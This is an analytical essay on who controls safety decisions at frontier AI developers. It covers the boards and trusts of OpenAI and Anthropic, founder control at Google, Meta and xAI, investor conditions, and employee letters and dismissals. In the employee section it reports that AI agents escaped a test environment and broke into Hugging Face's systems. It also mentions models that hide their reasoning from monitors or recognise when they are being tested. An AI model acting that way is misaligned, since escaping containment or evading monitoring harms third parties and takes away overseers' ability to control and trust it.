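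The employees' part makes this less one-sided, because founders who wanted to end the trust to release a dangerous model would have to win over the researchers who had tested it. But OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's staff also own shares that a long pause could make less valuable. The founders' votes protect the trust too, because a hostile investor who bought a large part of Anthropic's Class A stock could not abolish it without them.

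Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who does not care about the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public purpose. But the duty to balance that purpose against shareholders' returns is easy to satisfy.

### The trust and the pause pledge

Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 is the best public test so far of what the trust does when the company loosens a commitment. The company's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped models by how dangerous they were and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards. The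 essay also cites a critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a pause by one developer may only hand the lead to a less careful one. Critics could object that it gives a developer in a close race a reason to continue in the very situation where it had promised to stop. The cost of keeping the promise had also grown. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026.

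The trust could not veto the change. The 2023 policy required the board to approve amendments after consulting the trust, but the trustees could enforce their views only by replacing directors. They are not publicly known to have objected to the change or removed anyone over it.

Their silence has several possible explanations. The trustees may have agreed with the change, as many people who worry about AI risk could in good faith. They may have objected in private and lost, or won concessions that outsiders cannot identify. Or they may have disliked the change but thought it too small to justify a fight over the board. Aghion and Tirole's idea of contingent delegation predicts this last pattern, since a body that can intervene only with great difficulty will let many smaller disagreements pass. A record of what the trustees advised, published even a year or two later, would help distinguish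 these explanations.

The episode does show that Anthropic's pledge bound the company only as long as its own leaders and board wanted it to, because nobody at Anthropic had both the duty and the power to hold them to it.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Three other large American developers have no equivalent of the Foundation or the trust. One is Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which belongs to Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each, and together they cast just over half of Alphabet's votes. They do not run the company day to day, but they can replace the board that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

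Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has around 60% of the shareholder votes. The directors could dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him, so they can do little more than advise. Other shareholders have no more leverage than the directors. The Straits Times notes that for years Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

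xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, and its recent stock market listing concentrated power in his hands. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, as CNBC later reported.

Alphabet's and Meta's boards review risk mainly through committees that also oversee audits, financial controls, privacy and legal compliance. Such a committee can ask about a dangerous model, but it has many other duties and cannot outvote a controlling shareholder who wants to go ahead. A founder with secure control could also delay a model more easily than most chief executives, because he doesn't need to please the board or fear a fall in the share price. Safety decisions at these companies therefore depend heavily on what one or two people believe.

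| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can block a release | Who can remove the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation elects all of them | The company's board | Management, the board, or the Foundation's SSC | The Foundation can replace the company's board; its own directors choose their successors |
| Anthropic | The LTBT elects a majority; founders can decide the other seats | The board; the LTBT only by changing directors | Management or the board | The LTBT can remove its directors; founders and employees can overrule the LTBT, as thezvi reads the prospectus |
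| Google | Alphabet's shareholders; Page and Brin have just over half the votes | Alphabet's board | Management or Alphabet's board | Page and Brin together |
| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has a majority of votes | The board on paper, but Zuckerberg can replace it | Zuckerberg, or a board he can replace | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent company | SpaceX, where Musk holds most of the power | Musk | Musk |

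Board oversight appears limited across the wider industry, judging by developers' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and only three of the twelve developers had a risk committee at board level.

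This method measures what companies write down. A board might discuss dangerous models at every meeting without the framework mentioning it, and a company could earn credit for a committee that rarely meets. The scores date from December 2025, so they don't reflect later changes. Still, a committee with a written remit has grounds to demand information, and most of these developers' boards apparently had no such committee.

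### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people whom a company empowers to put its public purpose above its investors' returns. OpenAI's Foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees are examples. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because they gain nothing by defending the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. Nobody with money at stake can hold them to account, so they can harm investors and, by provoking a reaction, damage the mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble".

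Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements privately. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

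Boycotts and lawsuits followed. According to Fortune (2026), several American states, including Florida, Texas and New York, sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. An activist investor intervened, the chief executive resigned and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors, who had wanted to end sales they thought were inconsistent with the mission, and gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025. Fried told Fortune that the arrangement was "ill-considered" and that he had assumed nobody would copy it.

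Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as the second failure. Sam Altman's dismissal nearly destroyed the investors' holdings, and three of the four directors who had voted for it lost their seats. It may also have made OpenAI less safe, because researchers who cared about safety later left. By their count, only these two firms have ever had fully insulated guardians, and both arrangements collapsed.

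With only two cases, chance could have played a large part. If each such arrangement had a 50% chance of collapsing, both would collapse a quarter of the time, and even at 16%, both would collapse about once in forty times. Ben & Jerry's directors had also been in place for 21 years before the crisis, and OpenAI had had outside investors for more than four. That makes two collapses in about 25 years of operation, or one every twelve or thirteen years. Whether this is a bad record depends on what the guardians achieved in the quieter years, which is hard to know because they settled most disputes in private.

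The count also depends on a narrow definition. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, controls most of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk, which has many outside investors and has been very profitable. Unlike Ben & Jerry's directors, the foundation also owns a large part of the company and loses money when the company does. The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation, which weakens the comparison between OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's.

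Each failure could have other causes. Unilever's investors also reacted badly to its failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business in January 2022, so the guardians cannot have caused all of the lost value and probably did not cause the chief executive's departure. OpenAI's directors acted mainly because they did not trust what Altman told them. Any ordinary board may dismiss a chief executive for that, and it would have faced the same threat from staff if Microsoft had offered those employees jobs. The directors' insulation from investors explains why they could act without consulting Microsoft, but not why almost everyone signed the letter. Fried and Reiter also list Mira Murati among the most safety-oriented people who left, although she reportedly said her concern in 2023 was not mainly safety.

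Both cases suggest that guardians who use a drastic power in public, before securing support from anyone who can withstand the reaction, may lose both the dispute and their position. Ben & Jerry's directors had a legal agreement, but Unilever got around it. A lay overseer at an AI developer therefore has reason to gather allies and evidence before acting. The cases are a weak reason to let investors remove the overseer, because pressure from investors, among others, defeated the guardians.

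### Guardians who cannot act

Other critics think mission guardians are too weak to do harm or good. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, made this case in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the terms or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, goes further and describes the trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It also objects that at least one director appointed by the trust had no visible focus on catastrophic risk.

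The listing has partly resolved these concerns. The main terms are now in a public prospectus, the trust elects a majority of the board, and outside investors apparently cannot abolish it alone. But the worry now is that the trust is weak because the founders may be able to overrule it with their employees' help.

The complaint about expertise is stronger. Thezvi still sees the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. When Anthropic announced that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. Those skills are useful for choosing directors but less useful for deciding whether the directors have accepted a weak safety test. Because the trustees elect their own successors, a gap in expertise could last.

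Anthropic replies that it never meant the trust to run the company. It wanted trustees with no financial interest who would hold directors accountable for the public purpose as well as for profit, especially when the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, also presented the trust's limits as an advantage. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis, investors and clients asked him whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

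Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. Asked in 2023 whether something similar could happen there, she told TheWrap, "Yes, I think we could." She seems closer to the truth now that the trust elects most of the board. Israel was reassuring investors that no outside body would suddenly remove the chief executive, but he would have little reason to listen to a trust that could never bring about his removal, even through the directors it elects.

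OpenAI has answered similar doubts by pointing out that the nonprofit remains in control. The nonprofit does have formal authority, and the SSC's veto is more precise than any power Anthropic's trustees have. A committee that can hold back one model for a month can do so without a fight over who runs the company, so it can act on weaker evidence. But its members may never find a reason to use the veto if they share the company's view of what is safe, or if they hear about problems only after management has decided how to present them.

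## How do investors and shareholders press on safety decisions?

Investors can attach conditions to their funding, vote their shares, or move the share price by trading. Funding conditions have had the largest visible effect so far. They changed who profits from OpenAI but are not known to have changed any decision about a model. Shareholder votes have changed very little. Anthropic listed only in November 2026, so it is too early to tell how its share price affects its decisions.

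### Conditions on funding

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors, led by Thrive Capital, could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round at a valuation of $300 billion. It threatened to cut its own investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025.

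These investors wanted OpenAI to lift the limits on what they could earn, which had been 100 times their investment for its first outside investors. They did not ask for more or less safety, but lifting the limits affects it indirectly, because investors who would otherwise have reached their limit can then gain more when the company takes another risk that pays off.

It is hard to say how much the investors' conditions mattered, because OpenAI's leaders also wanted to convert. They may have used the deadline mainly to persuade others. The investors were also more flexible than the terms suggested. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, and SoftBank still invested the full amount. SoftBank apparently cared more about its returns than about who had final authority over safety.

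The deadline may even have strengthened oversight. OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could restructure, and with $10 billion at stake it had a reason to accept their conditions, including the safety committee's power to halt releases. However, the attorneys general might have obtained the same terms without the deadline.

Two of Anthropic's suppliers have attached different conditions to their investments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, tied to agreed milestones for delivering and deploying its chips. AMD paid $2.5 billion when Anthropic listed. Google had offered another $20 billion, subject to conditions. It bought $10 billion of stock at the listing, and the other $10 billion remains available. If Anthropic deployed AMD's chips more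 slowly, it could wait longer for the rest of AMD's money, though neither supplier is asking it to release a model sooner.

Suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can borrow and what happens if it fails to pay rent on equipment. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic. No safety decision can be traced to these rights.

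### Shareholder votes

Shareholders of a listed American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Most proposals are requests, which the board may legally ignore even if they pass. Proposals on AI have mostly asked for reports or more board oversight.

In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. Its proposals won roughly a sixth of the votes at each company. At Amazon, a proposal by the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, for a board committee on AI won roughly a tenth. At Microsoft that December, a proposal about how the company obtains data to train its models won a little over a third. None of the proposals passed. They sought more caution or disclosure, but none asked a company to hold back a model.

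The results at Alphabet and Meta understate how many outside investors agreed. If founders cast a share f of all votes and oppose a proposal, support among everyone else is

overall support / (1 − f).

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes, so if he voted against a shareholder proposal that received a sixth of the total, about 42% of the other votes were in favour. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes, the equivalent figure is about 34%. Both figures are probably too low, because some outside shareholders did not vote, which makes the founders' share of the votes cast larger than their share of all votes. No founder has a majority at Amazon or Microsoft, so the support of only a tenth of votes at Amazon reflects a real lack of interest among its investors.

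Founders' voting power also explains why other shareholders can rarely force a decision at founder-controlled companies. If every other shareholder at Meta voted against Zuckerberg, they would still have only 40% of the vote. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, the special share held by Anthropic's founders also counts in votes on shareholder proposals, so they can outvote everyone else there too. Amazon and Google, two of the investors with the most at stake, own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic by Zinner's figures, but they have little say at annual meetings because most of their shares carry no general voting rights.

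New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, favors more safety and objects to leaving control of Anthropic with seven founders. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, he accepts that a public benefit corporation could in theory strike the right balance between safety and growth, but complains that the founders' control gives "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism". An investor who wanted Anthropic to take more risks would face the same obstacle.

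A shareholder proposal that loses the vote can still embarrass a company or signal that large investors are unhappy. Zuckerberg can disregard that signal more easily than a chief executive who lacks voting control. Votes are therefore most likely to influence safety decisions at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, although a request for a report would probably affect a company's disclosures before its product releases.

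### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic warned prospective investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It also warned that its governance could lead to decisions that lower the value of its ordinary shares, The Straits Times reports. An investor who bought after reading these warnings will find it harder to complain that a delay was a surprise.

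Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings in Anthropic's are weak evidence of what it will do. Long lists of risks are common, according to Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The blogger thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, some investors may have bought shares without expecting an expensive pause.

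The prospectus also explains why a long pause would be expensive, even if no shareholders complained. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that revenue depends largely on how much customers use the models, while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain Anthropic's cash and raise the risk of default. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

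For now, though, the listing has made Anthropic less dependent on investors. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private sale, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. thezvi gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate, if holding back a model for six months cost a quarter of the company's revenue over that period, it would lose about $8 billion, or 7% of the $117 billion. If its leaders refused to delay a dangerous model in 2027 on the grounds that the company could not afford to, they would need to explain why, given these figures.

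Sources disagree about how soon Anthropic will need more money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions. According to thezvi, the company is already profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

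Law professors disagree about how much the share price will matter. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard expects it to react when Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts profits, and thinks this will give investors a reason to press the company, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, sets out the opposite argument, that directors elected by a trust are largely protected from the market and could tolerate a fall in the price. He doubts that this protection is enough, because Anthropic must also detect and report its own failures.

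Investors who disliked a delay could not remove the trust by themselves. NPR reports that dissolving it requires both the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders' votes, which makes a quick attempt to dissolve it less likely.

The founders and employees also have a financial interest in the share price. The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, or about $44 million each on average, though individual holdings must vary widely. A 10% fall would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so the same fall would cost a founder $2 billion, including $400 million not pledged to charity. In Stein's model of short-term pressure, managers sacrifice more long-term value when they care more about the current share price. Employees who plan to sell soon care a lot about that price,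 and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

Stein's model also predicts that companies will cut what investors cannot see. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's prospectus does not disclose how much it spends on safety research. Anthropic has said separately that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. Shareholders would not see a fall to 4% unless the company kept publishing the figure. Regular publication would also let outsiders check whether safety work shrinks before quarterly results or a new share sale.

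Dana Brakman Reiser, a law professor at Brooklyn Law School, told HeadTopics that a plunging share price could push a company to give up being a public benefit corporation, whatever its governance. The shoe company Allbirds gave up that status in 2026 after a long decline. But Allbirds was also leaving the shoe business for AI computing infrastructure, so its environmental purpose no longer fitted what it sold. Its decision is weak evidence of what a company that is growing quickly and has cash would do.

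Facebook is a closer comparison. The NDTV column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argues that after its 2012 listing, Facebook faced pressure for quarterly growth and used its mission of connecting people to justify features that kept users scrolling and amplified divisive posts. Zuckerberg already controlled the company's votes, so investors could not have forced him to do this. The column does not establish whether the share price influenced him anyway or he wanted the growth himself.

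Dario Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Nobody has yet tested the promise. The shares fell below their $83 offer price within days, but Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* cites a *Financial Times* analysis that a weak share price may not change management's priorities now that the company has raised so much. OpenAI, which has postponed its listing, could be more exposed to investor pressure if it goes public while still financing large losses.

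### Do investors gain from safety?

Investors might be expected to support safety because accidents destroy value. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Gadinis writes that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for predictability, whereas xAI relies heavily on advertising and so profits when its chatbot keeps people talking.

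Investors have at least tolerated one costly safety decision. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Mythos, from general release, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors", as its founders put it. Private investors still valued the company at $965 billion in May. The valuation doesn't show that they approved of the decision, because withholding a model as too dangerous also advertises the company's ability to build powerful models. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's belief that "the market will reward" safe AI, but also report its admission that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

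Even if accidents destroy value, shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, and other people bear the rest of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would add $30 billion to the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and that an accident would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders would gain on average from the release if the chance of an accident were below about 2%. The public as a whole, leaving out benefits to customers, would gain only if the chance were below about 0.3%. Between these figures, well-informed shareholders who care only about their returns would want a release that does more harm than good on average.

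Short-term holders bear even less of the risk. If an accident is equally likely at any time in the two years after a release, a shareholder who sells six months after the release avoids three-quarters of the risk. Their sale price would reflect the remaining risk only if buyers could judge it. Anthropic has told investors that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits its own ability to assess their safety, and buyers are unlikely to judge it any better.

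Diversification can weaken or strengthen an investor's interest in safety. A fund with 2% of its money in one developer loses at most 2% directly if that developer collapses, so it has little reason to study the developer's safety tests. But if the fund owns shares in every large developer, it also suffers when one company's accident brings regulation on them all, and it gains nothing when one takes customers from another. Such a fund should be more willing than a single developer's founders to support an industry-wide slowdown, though it would still ignore damage to people and businesses outside its portfolio.

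Investors, like everyone else, have an interest in avoiding an accident that would kill them. But professional fund managers often compete on annual results, and avoiding a disaster that would hit every fund gives none of them an advantage over the others.

Gadinis cites a July 2026 decision in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of ordinary corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". A director of such a company who wants to delay a model for safety reasons must therefore argue that the delay will eventually benefit shareholders, but a director of a public benefit corporation does not have to.

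Share prices could eventually provide some evidence of whether investors care more about accidents or delays. If they care mainly about accidents, a developer's shares should fall more after a serious incident than after a delay to prevent one. If shares fall more after delays, a leader who watches the price will learn to release early. Researchers would need many such events to separate their effects from those of other news, and would have to consider that a delay may reveal a danger investors had not known about.

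## What can employees obtain by letters, resignations and threats to leave?

Investors mostly learn about a model's dangers from the company. Researchers see those dangers firsthand, and many can tell whether a safety test was a good one, so they can give a lay board information it lacks. They often hold shares in their employer, and they are hard to replace because few people know how to train or test the largest models. Staff can also force a board to reverse a decision, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

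Even a single researcher's warning can help a board, because the directors can investigate it. A threat to leave works only if the leaders would miss the people making it. This puts safety researchers in a weak position, since a leader who cares little about their work won't feel he has lost much when they go. Shares weaken them further by giving everyone in the company a reason to keep quiet about anything that might lower the company's value. But shares also make a critic more believable if he loses money by speaking out.

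### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working for the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would let the contract lapse in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

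The letter named one contract, so staff could easily see whether Google had given way. The contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, although managers had hoped it would lead to much more military work. Google kept doing other work for the armed forces, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

A year later, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War. They asked their employers to keep refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signatories thought the government was exploiting each company's fear that the others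 would give in, and they wanted staff at each company to know where the others stood. However, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's exit agreements banned departing employees from ever criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After journalists published the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and it released former staff from the ban.

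OpenAI gave in within days to a handful of former employees. Its leaders could not dispute the terms, which were in writing and hard to defend at a company founded to benefit humanity. OpenAI lost very little by dropping them and did not have to change any decision about a model.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter titled "A Right to Warn". Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to support open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and outside experts, and for companies to protect staff who went public after other channels had failed.

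The letter's request for an anonymous channel addressed a weakness in how boards learn about their companies. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that the lawyers who reviewed Altman's conduct after his dismissal had given employees no way to share information confidentially. California later required large developers to provide an anonymous channel, but its legislators had several reasons to act, and it is unclear how much the letter influenced them.

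### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, on 28 July, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

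*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on launch day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to an unofficial copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). The total later passed 1,380, including 394 from OpenAI. The signatories made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's staff and a slightly smaller share of OpenAI's, though both companies were growing quickly. Almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names.

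Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's CNN article *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

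The letter is poor evidence that staff can influence their leaders, because many of the leaders already agreed with it. It also contained no requests to the companies, so a chief executive could sign it and approve a release without contradicting himself.

The letter's mild wording helped to attract signatures. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked only for preparation and avoided words such as "pause", so people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, said deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. A director reading the list of signatories would learn that many researchers were worried, but not which release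 or training run they would support stopping.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His post drew more than 100 million views within days.

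Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly, so he had no obvious financial motive. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the race would eventually force it to. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic and better evidence of what researchers there expected.

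Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed in his job, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. A director without technical expertise could learn more from this reply than from the resignation, because Hubinger was responsible for that work and had little to gain by admitting that it was behind.

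Coxon had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. After he left, three senators with very different views on AI backed the same bill, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported. On 12 September Amodei published a plan for slowing the industry down. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) says the plan followed researchers' public resignations.

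The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but Amodei had already signed a letter about pacing in July. The summer's incidents may also have influenced both men. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on the Hugging Face attack in late August, and its report shocked Coxon days before he resigned. Mills reports that Coxon finally quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while developers were under pressure to win. Coxon had not asked Anthropic for any particular change, so it's hard to say how far Amodei's plan satisfied him.

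Coxon's critics saw a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. He said he had made the decision alone and then taken advice from friends and people in AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He rejected the word "whistleblower" because he had revealed no company secrets.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

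Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on or argued for "monitorability". Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. New designs might let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

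The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. He said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

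Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, but Korbak worried that METR would see too little. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

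On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. To find the source, OpenAI's security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

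OpenAI first said the fired safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, without giving details. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings.

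The researchers gave these accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
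- Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, but it had not done so. She said she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

On 8 October they published a letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the SSC, the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, and to two advisory bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for *The Information* and said they had worked within the company's norms, some of which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. They did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to:

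- keep its September promise to embed outside safety assessors;
- avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor;
- protect open discussion, with clear written rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a note from its research leaders, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, and that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a research leader had told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. thezvi objects that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. OpenAI has since reported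 a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The SSC and the two advisory bodies do not appear to have replied publicly.

The evidence is still private, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether any of the three passed on secrets or what the further breach of trust was. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to *The Information*. The deleted messages might have cleared the researchers, but their deletion also makes OpenAI's suspicion easier to understand.

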